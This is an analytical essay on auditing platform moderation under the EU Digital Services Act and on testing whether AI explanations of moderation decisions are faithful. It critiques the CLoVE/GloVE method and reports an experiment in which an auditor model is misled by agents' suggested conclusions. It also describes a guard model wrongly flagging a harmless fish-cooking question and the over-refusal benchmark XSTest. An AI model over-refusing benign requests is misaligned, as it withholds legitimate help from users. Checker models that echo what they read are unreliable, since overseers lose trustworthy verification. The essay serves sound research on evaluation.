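| Process notices of illegal content diligently (Article 16(6)) | No conclusion | Not tested because of a Commission investigation |
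| Give users a statement of reasons (Article 17) | Positive, mostly with comments | Positive |

For Article 15, FTI read X's two transparency reports from the period, questioned staff in writing and in interviews, and watched a live demonstration of how X compiled the figures by hand. It reached a negative conclusion because X had left out the grounds of users' complaints, the possible error rates of its automated tools and the safeguards applied to them. FTI then recommended that X describe the tools, their purpose and the safeguards, but did not repeat the point about error rates.

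For Article 17, FTI relied on written statements from X, interviews, notice templates and what it called a "limited amount" of material from actual cases. The real notices matched the templates, which satisfied FTI, but it could not review the whole template library. FTI criticized X because advertisers had to log in to an advertising tool to learn of a restriction and were not clearly told which rule they had broken. It also found that notices about paused advertising revenue did not consistently explain how to contest the decision.

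All of this supports the claim that X gave reasons, but it is little evidence that the reasons were true, since a notice matches its template equally well when the model behind the decision is faulty. FTI's team included a data scientist experienced in assessing machine learning models, but the procedures FTI recorded for Articles 15 and 17 include no experiments on a model. FTI also used a looser standard than the Commission's regulation, which calls for a high level of assurance. FTI understood reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate for the likely benefits.

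FTI came closest to seeing the rules behind X's decisions when it examined how X handles reports of illegal content. X said its agents review cases against internal policies and laws. FTI asked for a list and samples of those policies, but X refused, claiming legal privilege. FTI noted that the processes X described appeared to meet the requirement, but it recorded no conclusion because it had no material evidence. An auditor ought to withhold a conclusion when it can't check an explanation, and the same reasoning would apply to an explanation of a model.

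BDO listed eleven steps for Article 15. One was an inquiry with X, and the other ten were inspections of the published transparency report or the website that hosts it. The steps cover orders from authorities, user notices, trusted flaggers, complaints and the use of automated tools. None mentions accuracy or error rates, although BDO quotes the full requirement to report them among its criteria. X may have added the missing figures after FTI's audit, but BDO's positive conclusion doesn't establish that it did.

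For Article 17, BDO inspected templates and at least one notice sent to a user. The published version redacts the details of what BDO inspected, so the size of any sample is unknown. BDO judged the clarity of the templates against a benchmark X provided. It rated as low the inherent risk of non-compliance with Article 17(3), which lists what a notice must contain.

BDO found that X's systems select and fill in the templates automatically, based on the restriction imposed and other information in the moderation system. If the Ruritanian platform worked the same way, a removal under the clause on national origin would trigger the sentence on national origin, regardless of which words had raised the score.

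DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) criticises X for replacing FTI with BDO after unfavourable findings instead of working on FTI's recommendations. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a less demanding one, and BDO's steps on Article 15 were less demanding on the point where X had failed. However, the sequence of events does not prove why X changed firms, and X's practices may have improved between the two periods.

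### Has any auditor tested a model explanation?

FTI's published procedures for Articles 15, 16(6) and 17 and BDO's for Articles 14(4) to 21 contain no explanation of a moderation model's output. Neither firm reports marked words, a contrastive rule or a model's written reasons, so neither tested such an explanation for faithfulness. BDO's appendix on methods lists three techniques for testing controls: asking knowledgeable people, observing processes and inspecting records. The list does not include submitting test sentences, such as "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful", to a classifier. Both reports black out descriptions of the evidence, so the evidence could have included an explanation that does not appear in the published text.

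Other firms have expressly declined to give an opinion on algorithms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel's essay on the reports published at the end of 2024, quotes the accounting firm EY's audit of YouTube, which gave no opinion or assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits, in KPMG's audit of TikTok and in Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY said this was because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may repeat the biases of their programmers, but Holznagel argues that such a suspicion is a reason to investigate.

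One procedure in EY's audit of YouTube resembles a test of an explanation. EY inspected the documentation and code of the recommender system, the software that selects videos for users, and determined that its main parameters matched those YouTube had described to the public. This compared a public explanation with the system itself, which neither FTI nor BDO reports doing for X's notices, though Holznagel treats it as box-ticking. But finding a parameter in the code doesn't show how much influence it has. An auditor could likewise confirm that the Ruritanian classifier takes the whole post as input without learning that one word determines most of the score.

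### Duties that auditors left out

In several audits, the auditor did not assess the duties most relevant to explanations. EY skipped fourteen provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including Article 17(1), the basic duty to give reasons, and Article 24(5), the duty to submit those reasons to the database. EY argued that the Commission's ongoing investigation of Meta might produce significant contrary evidence.

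The practice has continued. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that KPMG's 2026 audit of TikTok did not assess the protection of minors, transparency obligations or the tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating those areas. They do not list the individual articles of the Act that the audit left out. KPMG's report therefore gives no independent view of whether TikTok complied in those areas. According to KPMG (2026), two other large services, the shopping platform Temu and the adult site XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

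Auditors defend these gaps in their reports. BDO left ten provisions of the DSA untested at X and said it had not obtained enough documentation about the Commission's reasons for investigating. Deloitte gave a similar explanation for the online shop Shein, where the Commission's information remained confidential. Without that information an auditor can't predict what the Commission will find, but this doesn't explain why it can't run its own tests. FTI assessed X's handling of systemic risks and documented shortcomings while the Commission was investigating the same subject.

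Holznagel also argues that nothing in Article 37 expressly lets an auditor skip auditing a duty because a regulator is investigating it. In Holznagel's view, opening an investigation can even give an auditor the reasonable doubts that make tests mandatory. It should therefore lead to more testing, but in these audits it led to none.

He also criticises how auditors decide what counts as compliance. Under its agreement with Meta, EY could not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. For instance, Meta defined the "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. An auditor on these terms would struggle to object to an unfaithful reason, because it would first have to interpret Article 17 as requiring a faithful one.

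Platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day, so auditors have to rely partly on checking procedures instead of individual decisions. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examines the audit reports of nineteen platforms and search engines and compares platform auditors to financial auditors, who check how a bank monitors suspicious activity without reviewing every transaction. Zornetta also points out that financial auditors have standards and methods developed over decades, while platforms have used different formats and metrics. Auditors who check moderation procedures would have to check how the platform itself tests whether its models follow its policies. In the parts of the X audits that deal with notices, neither firm describes having seen a procedure for this.

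### A restriction without a notice

In October 2023, X reduced the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, after he posted criticism of an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material. X did not tell him, and he found out because other people had trouble finding his account. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act by failing to give him a proper statement of reasons. In a separate judgment under the GDPR, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him and ordered X to provide information about it.

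The DSA judgment concerned the lack of an adequate reason, so the court did not have to decide how to test whether a reason is faithful. The restriction and the judgment both fell within the period that FTI audited, but FTI's reservations about Article 17 concerned only advertisers and advertising revenue. A single breach does not refute a finding that X mostly complied. However, FTI had studied templates and notices that X had sent, and an auditor cannot find restrictions imposed without notice by sampling notices. To find them, an auditor has to start from the log of restrictions and look for the matching notices.

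### Appeals and reversals

Appeals are the largest source of information about decisions that platforms later reverse. According to the Commission's figures, platforms reversed about 30 percent of roughly 165 million contested decisions, or about 50 million. A reversal does not necessarily mean the explanation was false, because a platform can change the outcome even when the stated reason accurately describes what the model did.

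Suppose the Ruritanian user appeals and shows that she was quoting the villain of a play, so a reviewer restores the post. The model had scored the post highly because it attacked people for their national origin, which was the reason given in the notice. The explanation was therefore faithful, but the decision was wrong because the model lacked the context. The platform might also restore the post after raising its threshold to 0.95, which would not be evidence against the original reason.

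The opposite error is harder to detect. If the model that reacts to the word "Ruritanian" removes the original post, a reviewer will uphold the removal, and it will enter the statistics as a correct decision despite the false reason.

Records of reversals may not help much either. BDO found that X records the grounds for a reversal by referring to its policies or terms. Such an entry can show, for example, that a post about a Ruritanian bakery did not break the clause on national origin, but it may not show that the classifier flagged the post because of a single word. An engineer would have to examine the model to find that out.

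Users can supply some of the missing information if the appeal form lets them. Meta must add a text box under commitments that became binding in November 2026, and the bakery owner could at least use it to write that her post attacked nobody. X had a free-text field but said that the answers were too varied to report by category, and FTI recommended using multiple-choice options or something similar instead. Categories would make complaints easier to count, but a complaint that every post mentioning Ruritania disappears would probably end up under "other". A form with both would give the auditor totals and leads. Neither change requires the platform to tell the user what drove the model's score.

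## How are contrastive rules produced, and what does a verifier model check?

Neither of X's auditors reported receiving a contrastive rule, so the evidence on how well such rules describe a model comes from research. In October 2025, Gajcin and colleagues at IBM Research published a two-part method for producing them. CLoVE (Contrastive Local Verifiable Explanations) produces a rule for one decision. GloVE (Global Verifiable Explanations) condenses many of these rules into a short list that should describe the model's overall behaviour. An auditor might use a CLoVE rule as evidence that certain features influenced the removal of the Ruritanian post, and a GloVE list as evidence that the system applies the published rule. "Verifiable" in both names refers to checks by other models, so the rules' value as evidence depends on what those checks compare.

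### How CLoVE explains one decision

Guard models often return only a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", so CLoVE gets the wording of its explanation from a different model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model called the generator receives the text and a label and writes out reasons for that label. A further prompt condenses the reasons into a few short concepts. The generator does this for every possible label, including the ones the guard model did not choose.
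2. LIME, which scores copies of the text with words deleted, finds the words that pushed the guard model towards each label.
3. A language model acting as the verifier receives one concept and the list of words for the same label, and answers whether the words support the concept. CLoVE discards the concept if the answer is no.
4. The surviving concepts for the guard model's actual label go after BECAUSE, and those for the other labels go after DESPITE.

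Gajcin and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a guard model wrongly labels harmful. LIME finds that "cut off" counts towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" count towards "harmless". The method produces this final explanation: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

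As in the Minecraft example, the DESPITE half points to an exception that the policy may lack, here one for food preparation.

But the words support the four concepts to very different degrees. "Cutting off heads" restates "cut off", and "culinary context" follows from "fish" and "cooking". "Distressing imagery" is an interpretation. "Genuine inquiry" is hard to derive from "fish" and "cooking", because a prank question about fish would contain the same two words. The verifier still approved it, which means only that a language model classified the concept as compatible with the words.

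### Does the verifier test causes?

CLoVE's algorithm does not verify that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", although Gajcin and colleagues make this stronger claim. The verifier receives only a concept and a list of words, and it does not rerun the guard model. The guard model processes altered text only during the LIME step, which deletes words rather than concepts. CLoVE therefore provides experimental evidence that the words "cut off" raise the score, and a language model's opinion that "cut off" supports "distressing imagery".

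To test the causal claim, someone would change the concept and leave the rest of the text alone. For the fish prompt, they could rewrite the question as "How do I prepare some whole fish I am cooking?" and run it through the guard model. If the output changed to "harmless", that would be evidence that the mention of cutting mattered. But a single rewrite changes several words at once, so a careful tester would try more than one.

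Even a word on LIME's list may not change the outcome when it is deleted. In the Ruritanian example, deleting "home" would lower the score only to 0.83, so the platform would still remove the post. Yet a verifier could use "home" to approve the concept "call for expulsion", and the finished rule would not show that this concept made no difference to the outcome.

Other researchers build global explanations from counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different label. *GIFT* (Zablocki et al., 2026) does this for image classifiers. The approach requires more runs of the model and a way to produce realistic alterations, but it shows directly how the classifier responds to each altered input.

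CLoVE's weaker check can still catch some false explanations. Suppose the generator proposes "attack on a national group" for both models that removed the Ruritanian post. For the model that responds to the attack, LIME returns "parasites" and "Ruritanian", and the verifier should approve the concept. For the model that reacts to almost any mention of Ruritania, LIME returns "Ruritanian" and little else. A strict verifier would reject the concept in this case, since naming a nationality is not attacking it, but a lenient one would accept it because the word names a national group.

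If the strict verifier rejected every concept, the BECAUSE clause would be empty, so an auditor would know that something was wrong but not what. The true explanation is "any mention of Ruritania". The verifier can only filter the concepts the generator proposes, and a language model asked to justify calling the post hateful is unlikely to propose that one.

### How GloVE combines the rules

GloVE turns a collection of CLoVE rules into a graph. Each concept is a node, grouped with others that support the same label. Links run from each rule's BECAUSE concepts to its DESPITE concepts.

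Suppose the Ruritanian platform has two rules. One reads "violating BECAUSE insult to a national group DESPITE complaint about landlords", and the other reads "violating BECAUSE call for expulsion DESPITE quotation from a play". GloVE shrinks the graph by repeating the following steps:

1. It selects concepts that support the same label and have similar meanings, such as "insult to a national group" and "call for expulsion". It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
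2. A language model suggests several headings that might cover them, such as "hostility towards a national group" or "offensive content".
3. FactReasoner, a tool that some of the same IBM researchers built for checking facts in long texts, estimates the probability that each concept entails each heading. A concept entails a heading if anything that fits the concept also fits the heading.
4. GloVE picks the heading that the most concepts entail with a probability above a set threshold. It replaces those concepts with the heading and moves their links to it.

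FactReasoner helps prevent headings that don't fit the concepts beneath them, but the selection favours broad headings. Every insult and every call for expulsion is offensive content, so "offensive content" will get at least as many votes as "hostility towards a national group". The broad heading omits the detail an auditor needs to check whether the platform enforces its clause on national origin.

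Gajcin and colleagues show that merging preserves the links between concepts. Merging also creates combinations that no local rule contained. In the example, the merged rule links "hostility towards a national group" to both "complaint about landlords" and "quotation from a play". It therefore covers an insult quoted from a play, although neither original rule described how the model treats such an insult.

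### Reading the extracted rules

When the merging ends, GloVE writes one rule for each remaining concept. The example would produce "violating IF hostility towards a national group DESPITE complaint about landlords, quotation from a play". The rule applies to a post if the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts are present. Only a concept with no links becomes a plain IF rule.

GloVE's definition of DESPITE differs from the ordinary meaning of "despite". Under this definition, the rule does not cover a post that contains only "Ruritanians are parasites. Send them home", because neither DESPITE concept is present, though another rule in the list might cover it. Most readers would take the rule to mean that hostility leads to removal even when the post is also a complaint or a quotation. An auditor who read it that way would wrongly conclude that this rule covers the post.

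The list can also contain contradictory rules. If the guard model labels one fish question harmful and a similar one harmless, GloVE can extract both "harmful IF cutting DESPITE culinary context" and "harmless IF culinary context DESPITE cutting". Both rules apply to any text about cutting up food, and they predict opposite labels. Such a pair accurately reflects the model's inconsistency, which an auditor would want to know about, but it can't be used to predict how the model will label the next such text.

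### A lower bound that can exceed 1

Gajcin and colleagues also claim a mathematical guarantee for GloVE's headings. Let P(c) be the probability that a concept c applies, t the threshold that FactReasoner's estimates must exceed, and N the number of rounds of merging. The claim is that, for every heading h that remains at the end,

P(h) > t^N × (P(c₁) + P(c₂) + … + P(cₙ)),

where the sum runs over the concepts in the original graph.

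This can't be right as stated. If two concepts each apply to 60 percent of texts, with a threshold of 0.9 and one round of merging, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and no probability can exceed 1.

A weaker version holds. If a concept c entails a heading h with probability at least t, then P(h) is at least the probability that both apply, which is at least t × P(c). Repeating the argument over N rounds gives P(h) ≥ t^N × P(c) for any single concept that GloVE merged into the heading. Adding the probabilities of several concepts is valid only if the concepts all belong to that heading and never occur together. The fish prompt violates this condition because "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" appear in the same rule.

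The weaker guarantee also shrinks quickly. With a threshold of 0.9, after five rounds it ensures only that the heading applies at least 59 percent as often as the original concept. Even a correct bound would be little help to an auditor, because it concerns how often a heading applies to texts, not whether the heading affects the guard model's decisions.

### Fidelity on seven datasets

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether GloVE's rules describe a model. Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on two guard models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard and a 5-billion-parameter version of IBM's own guard model. *Granite Guardian* describes the IBM family as covering risks in both prompts and responses, including social bias, profanity and violence. The seven datasets consist mostly of requests to chatbots and exchanges with them, so the results may not apply to social media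 posts.

The main measure is fidelity, the share of texts on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the guard model. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison method, GELPE. GELPE finds the words that matter in individual decisions and fits a decision tree to them, so its rules refer to words, whereas GloVE's refer to concepts.

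| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

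GloVE's fidelity ranges from 0.57 to 0.98. For Granite Guardian, it averages 0.85, compared with 0.52 for GELPE, the baseline. For Llama Guard, GloVE averages 0.78 and GELPE 0.80, so the researchers' statement that GloVE outperforms the baseline holds for only one of the two models on this measure. GloVE scores higher than GELPE for Llama Guard on F1, which combines precision and recall for one label. On XSTest, for example, GloVE's F1 is 0.66 and GELPE's is 0.08.

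Some of the published figures conflict. GloVE's rules disagree with Llama Guard on 3 percent of the HarmBench prompts, but their accuracy against the correct labels differs from Llama Guard's by 5 points. If both figures come from the same prompts, the accuracy gap cannot exceed 3 points, because two sets of answers can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. An auditor who received these figures from a platform would have to ask for the individual predictions.

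### What a rule that always answers "harmful" would score

A rule can easily reach high fidelity when most prompts in a dataset are harmful. If a guard model labels 97 of 100 prompts harmful, the rule "everything is harmful" has a fidelity of 0.97, but it doesn't explain how the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, and GELPE's results imply that Granite Guardian labelled about 99 percent of them harmful. GELPE's rules disagreed with Granite Guardian on 78 percent of the prompts and were 78 points less accurate, so Granite Guardian must have been right wherever they disagreed. On the other 22 percent, GELPE's F1 implies that both labelled most prompts harmful. The always-harmful rule would therefore have scored about 0.99, above GloVE's 0.95. It would also roughly match GELPE's 0.99 for Llama Guard on SimpleSafetyTests and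 HarmBench.

Datasets with a mix of labels are more informative. GloVE's most convincing result is 0.83 for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod. GELPE's figures for the same dataset imply that a rule that always gives the same answer would score at most about 0.69, so GloVE's rules captured something real about the model. XSTest, which checks whether models are too quick to treat harmless prompts as dangerous, is the closest dataset to the fish question and the Ruritanian bakery. On XSTest, GloVE's fidelity was 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for Llama Guard, which means the rules mispredicted Llama Guard's answer on two in five prompts.

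An auditor could avoid the problem by asking for separate fidelity scores on "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts. The always-harmful rule would score 1.00 on the "harmful" verdicts and 0 on the "harmless" ones.

This would not catch rare faults, however. The defective Ruritanian model might behave sensibly except that it removes harmless posts about Ruritania, which make up one post in a thousand. A rule set that described the sensible behaviour perfectly but omitted the fault would have a fidelity of 0.999, even though it left out the behaviour the bakery owner complained about.

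### When the rules are sturdier than the model

Gajcin and colleagues also reworded the test prompts and added simple disturbances such as missing spaces and swapped words, then measured how far accuracy fell. They count small drops for GloVE's rules as a strength, but an explanation should fail where the model fails. Under one rewording strategy, HIDE, Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod fell by 29 points while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4.

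The rules and the model had started with nearly equal accuracy, so after the rewording they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the texts or more, and the rules no longer described the model. An auditor relying on the rules would conclude that Granite Guardian handles disguised content well after it had stopped doing so.

### Removing FactReasoner

To find out how much the entailment check contributes, Gajcin and colleagues ran GloVE without FactReasoner. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm and from 0.99 to 0 on SimpleSafetyTests. They write that fidelity fell on every dataset, but their table shows it rising from 0.93 to 1.00 on HarmBench.

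Poorly worded headings probably don't fully explain a drop all the way to zero. A rule set that always predicted "harmless" would also score zero on a dataset where the guard model labels everything harmful. Without the check, GloVE may have lost the rules that predict "harmful".

For Llama Guard, removing FactReasoner lowered fidelity on SafeRLHF from 0.77 to 0.32, made almost no difference on three datasets, and raised fidelity on two. On OpenAIMod, fidelity rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while F1 dropped to zero. An F1 of zero means the rules never matched Llama Guard on the label being scored, so all the agreement was on the other label. A rule that always gave that other label would have scored at least 0.73, well above the full GloVE method's 0.56.

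GloVE's own scores also differed between the main experiment and this one. For Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod, the full method scored 0.83 in the first and 0.74 in the second. Whatever the cause, an auditor should not treat a difference of a few points between two rule sets as meaningful without repeated runs.

### Can people use the rules?

Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their organisation and split them into two groups. One group received GloVE's rules for XSTest and the other received GELPE's. Each participant saw ten prompts and predicted whether the guard model would classify each one as harmful. The GloVE group was right 60 percent of the time and the GELPE group 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about two answers out of ninety.

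The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of rule helped. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants did rate GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but the researchers compared several ratings, and one result at that level among several is not surprising. The researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

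A rule list with high fidelity would be a poor answer to a request from the Commission if officials could not use it to predict how the system would treat a new post.

### Later uses of the method

Since 2025, members of the same group have applied GloVE to new problems. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to assess the risks of three AI systems from the viewpoints of different people, such as surgeons and patients for a medical tool. GloVE then produced an IF … DESPITE rule for each viewpoint. Where two viewpoints disagreed about a risk, the researchers compared the IF clause of one rule with the DESPITE clause of the other. A close match indicates that both rules refer to the same consideration but give it opposite weight.

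An auditor could compare two moderation models this way. If one keeps the Ruritanian post because it is a complaint about landlords, and the other removes it despite the complaint, the auditor can see from the two rules exactly where the models disagree. Yadav and colleagues found disagreements on 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detection system and 10 of 47 for the medical tool. The viewpoints were all simulated, and these counts do not measure whether the rules match the model's actual reasons.

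Their check for sensitivity to wording is more directly useful. They described each situation in several paraphrases and kept a risk only if the model named it for every paraphrase that produced any risks. CLoVE could apply the same filter and drop any concept that disappears when someone rewords the post. This would keep unstable concepts from reaching the auditor, though the remaining ones could still be unfaithful.

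Gajcin's *Customising safety policies of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using the method on an OpenAI guard model that takes its policy as text. The method distils the policy into rules, which a person then uses to add conditions, definitions or examples to the policy. Gajcin reports that accuracy on a test set increased but gives no figures. Better accuracy would show that the rules help people write policies, but not that the rules describe how the model reached its earlier verdicts.

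### When a checking model repeats what it reads

CLoVE's verifier receives a proposed conclusion and the evidence for it. An experiment from September 2026 suggests that this is risky. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents handled successive stages, from certifying raw materials to delivering goods to a shop. Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing record, at one of the first five stages. Each agent filed a report that could include its observations and the stage it suspected. A separate auditor model then had to name the stage where the fault began.

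In 95 percent of cases, the auditor named a stage that at least one agent had suggested. When the agents were built on GPT-4.1 Mini, none of them suggested the true stage in 59.5 percent of cases, and the auditor was right in only 4.1 percent of those. Picking one of the five stages at random would have been right 20 percent of the time. When the same auditor read the original documents for those cases instead of the agents' reports, it was right 60.3 percent of the time, which shows that it was capable of finding the fault and that the agents' suggestions had misled it.

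Arslan then deleted the clause in the reports that stated the suspected stage and left the observations unchanged. The auditor's accuracy rose by 41.2 percentage points where the agents had been wrong and fell by 14.7 where they had been right. On those figures, deleting the clause raises the auditor's overall accuracy if the agents are wrong more than about 26 percent of the time (14.7 divided by the sum of 14.7 and 41.2).

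The deletion was an exploratory follow-up, after the study's main hypothesis had failed. But Arslan specified in advance a check on two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and deleting wrong suggestions improved their accuracy too, by between 8.5 and 39.0 points. Supply chains differ greatly from content moderation, and naming one stage out of several is a different task from approving a concept. In both cases, however, a model receives a conclusion and has to decide whether the evidence supports it.

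CLoVE could adopt a version of the same remedy. The verifier would receive only LIME's words and generate a concept from them, which would then be compared with the generator's concept. Given only "Ruritanian", the verifier would probably produce "a nationality" and not "an attack on a national group". The check would also reject some correct concepts because the verifier failed to reproduce them from a few isolated words, just as Arslan's auditor lost accuracy where the agents had been right.

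Longer explanations may make a verifier less reliable. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi had language models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning, while stronger judges were more selective. If a platform uses a small, cheap verifier to check millions of written explanations, that verifier is closer to the weaker judges.

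### Do written rules make a verifier stricter?

CLoVE's verifier checks whether words "support" a concept, and the fish example suggests that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An obvious remedy is to write down what counts as support. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules on a different task, in which verifier models checked solar-cell data that other models had extracted from scientific papers. The rules specified which differences to accept, such as two names for the same chemical, and which to reject, such as a ratio with its numbers reversed.

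With the rules, three commercial models agreed with human experts on all but a few decisions per thousand. The researchers also compared the decisions of ten open-weight models from four families with those of their best verifier. In three of the four families, the smallest model with the rules matched that verifier more closely than the largest model without them. Auditors could therefore run a small verifier on their own computers, using rules that anyone can inspect.

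Almost all of the improvement came from correcting wrong rejections, though. Without rules, the models rejected correct values because the wording was unfamiliar. Two of the open-weight models instead accepted wrong values, and the rules did not help them. Yao and colleagues conclude that rules for recognising equivalent values cannot make a lenient verifier stricter. For an auditor, lenience is the more serious fault, because every false explanation the verifier accepts enters the evidence as verified.

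### How much does acceptance prove?

Suppose that 70 percent of a platform's explanations are faithful, and that a verifier accepts 90 percent of the faithful ones and 40 percent of the unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 700 are faithful and the verifier accepts 630 of them. It also accepts 120 of the 300 unfaithful ones. So 630 of the 750 accepted explanations, or 84 percent, are faithful.

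Acceptance therefore raises an auditor's confidence that an explanation is true from 70 to 84 percent. This is a useful gain, but nearly one in six accepted explanations is still false. Across a million removals, 120,000 users would have an explanation that passed verification but misdescribed the model. The table shows how the results for the 1,000 explanations change when one of the assumptions is changed.

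| Assumption | Faithful and accepted | Unfaithful and accepted | Share of accepted explanations that are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 630 | 120 | 84% |
| The verifier accepts 99% of faithful explanations | 693 | 120 | 85% |
| The verifier accepts only 20% of unfaithful explanations | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| Only 40% of explanations are faithful to begin with | 360 | 240 | 60% |

The written rules mostly corrected the solar-cell verifiers' wrong rejections, which barely changes the result. Halving the wrong acceptances has a much larger effect. The same verifier is also far less useful for a platform whose explanations are mostly false, and that is where an auditor needs it most.

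Adding a second verifier with the same error rates would raise the share to 92 percent if the two made their mistakes independently. If both accepted the same false explanations and rejected the same true ones, the share would stay at 84 percent. Arslan used different models for the agents and the auditor for this reason, but warns that even models from separate developers can share biases.

CLoVE also checks concepts one at a time, so the more unfaithful concepts a generator proposes, the more likely the verifier is to accept at least one, even if no one intends this. If the generator proposes five unfaithful concepts and the verifier has a 40 percent chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 92 percent (1 minus 0.6 to the power of 5), again assuming independent mistakes.

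All of these figures are invented, because Gajcin and colleagues report how well GloVE's final rules match the guard models but not how often CLoVE's verifier wrongly accepts a concept. An auditor would need that number before relying on the verifier's approval. The auditor could estimate it by training a test model with a known fault, such as treating every mention of Ruritania as hateful, generating explanations that attribute the model's decisions to an attack on national origin, and counting how many the verifier accepts.

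## Does the explanation name the parts of the post that drove the decision?

CLoVE's verifier approves a concept without rerunning the guard model. An auditor with a working copy of a moderation model can do better by changing the post and recording how the score changes. Most such tests need no access to the model's internals, but their results depend on how the auditor changes the post.

### Keeping the cited words and deleting them

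Two common measures start from s(x), the score the model gives to post x, and R, the set of words the explanation cites.

- **Sufficiency** is the score lost when the tester keeps only the cited words: s(x) − s(only R). A low value is good, because it means those words produce nearly the same score without the rest of the post.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the score lost when the tester deletes the cited words: s(x) − s(x without R). A high value is good, because it means the score depended on them.

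Suppose an auditor has two explanations for the removal of the Ruritanian post, which scored 0.91.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited words | "Ruritanian", "parasites" | "Ruritanian", "Send them all home" |
| Score with only the cited words | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Score without the cited words | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |

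B is better on sufficiency and A is better on comprehensiveness. This can happen because the post contains two attacks, an insult and a call for expulsion. B's words, "Ruritanian. Send them all home", get a high score by themselves, partly because they omit "landlords", the one word that counted against removal. But deleting them leaves the insult "landlords are parasites", which still scores 0.60, whereas deleting A's words removes both the nationality and the insult.

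Sun uses a version of these measures that counts how often the prediction changes instead of how far the score falls, and averages the results over lists of different lengths. Under this version, A and B would tie for the Ruritanian post. The platform would remove a post made up of either set of cited words, since both score above 0.80, and would leave the post up if either set were deleted from it. If the threshold were 0.50, A would do better, because the post would still score 0.60 without B's words and be removed.

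### Checking the weights

LIME gives each word a weight, which amounts to a prediction of how much the score will fall without that word. Infidelity measures how wrong such predictions are:

infidelity = average of (predicted loss − actual loss)²

The average covers a chosen set of altered posts, and a low value is good. In the example, LIME gave "parasites" a weight of 0.34, "Ruritanian" 0.28, "home" 0.08 and "landlords" −0.05. The auditor can compare these weights with the scores already obtained for the four altered posts.

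| Text that remains | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "landlords are. Send them all home" | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| "landlords are parasites" | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| "Ruritanian parasites" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "Ruritanian. Send them all home" | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Over the first three texts, infidelity is about 0.002. Adding the last text raises it to about 0.021, ten times as much. LIME's simple sum doesn't capture that a nationality and a call for expulsion are enough for a high score when "landlords" is absent. A platform that left the last text out of the test could report that its weights were very accurate.

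### Three explanations that each win once

Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features that gives one input a score of 20. Deleting one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations, each of which assigns a weight to every feature. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, only the two highest-weighted features count as cited.

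| Weights on features 1 to 4 | Cited features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The weights 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the effect of deleting each feature. Their infidelity is zero because each altered input in this example lacks only one feature. Yet the explanation comes last on both other measures. Without the other features, features 1 and 2 together score only 1 point, while features 3 and 4 together score 6. An auditor who knows the effect of deleting each feature on its own still doesn't know what happens when two are deleted together.

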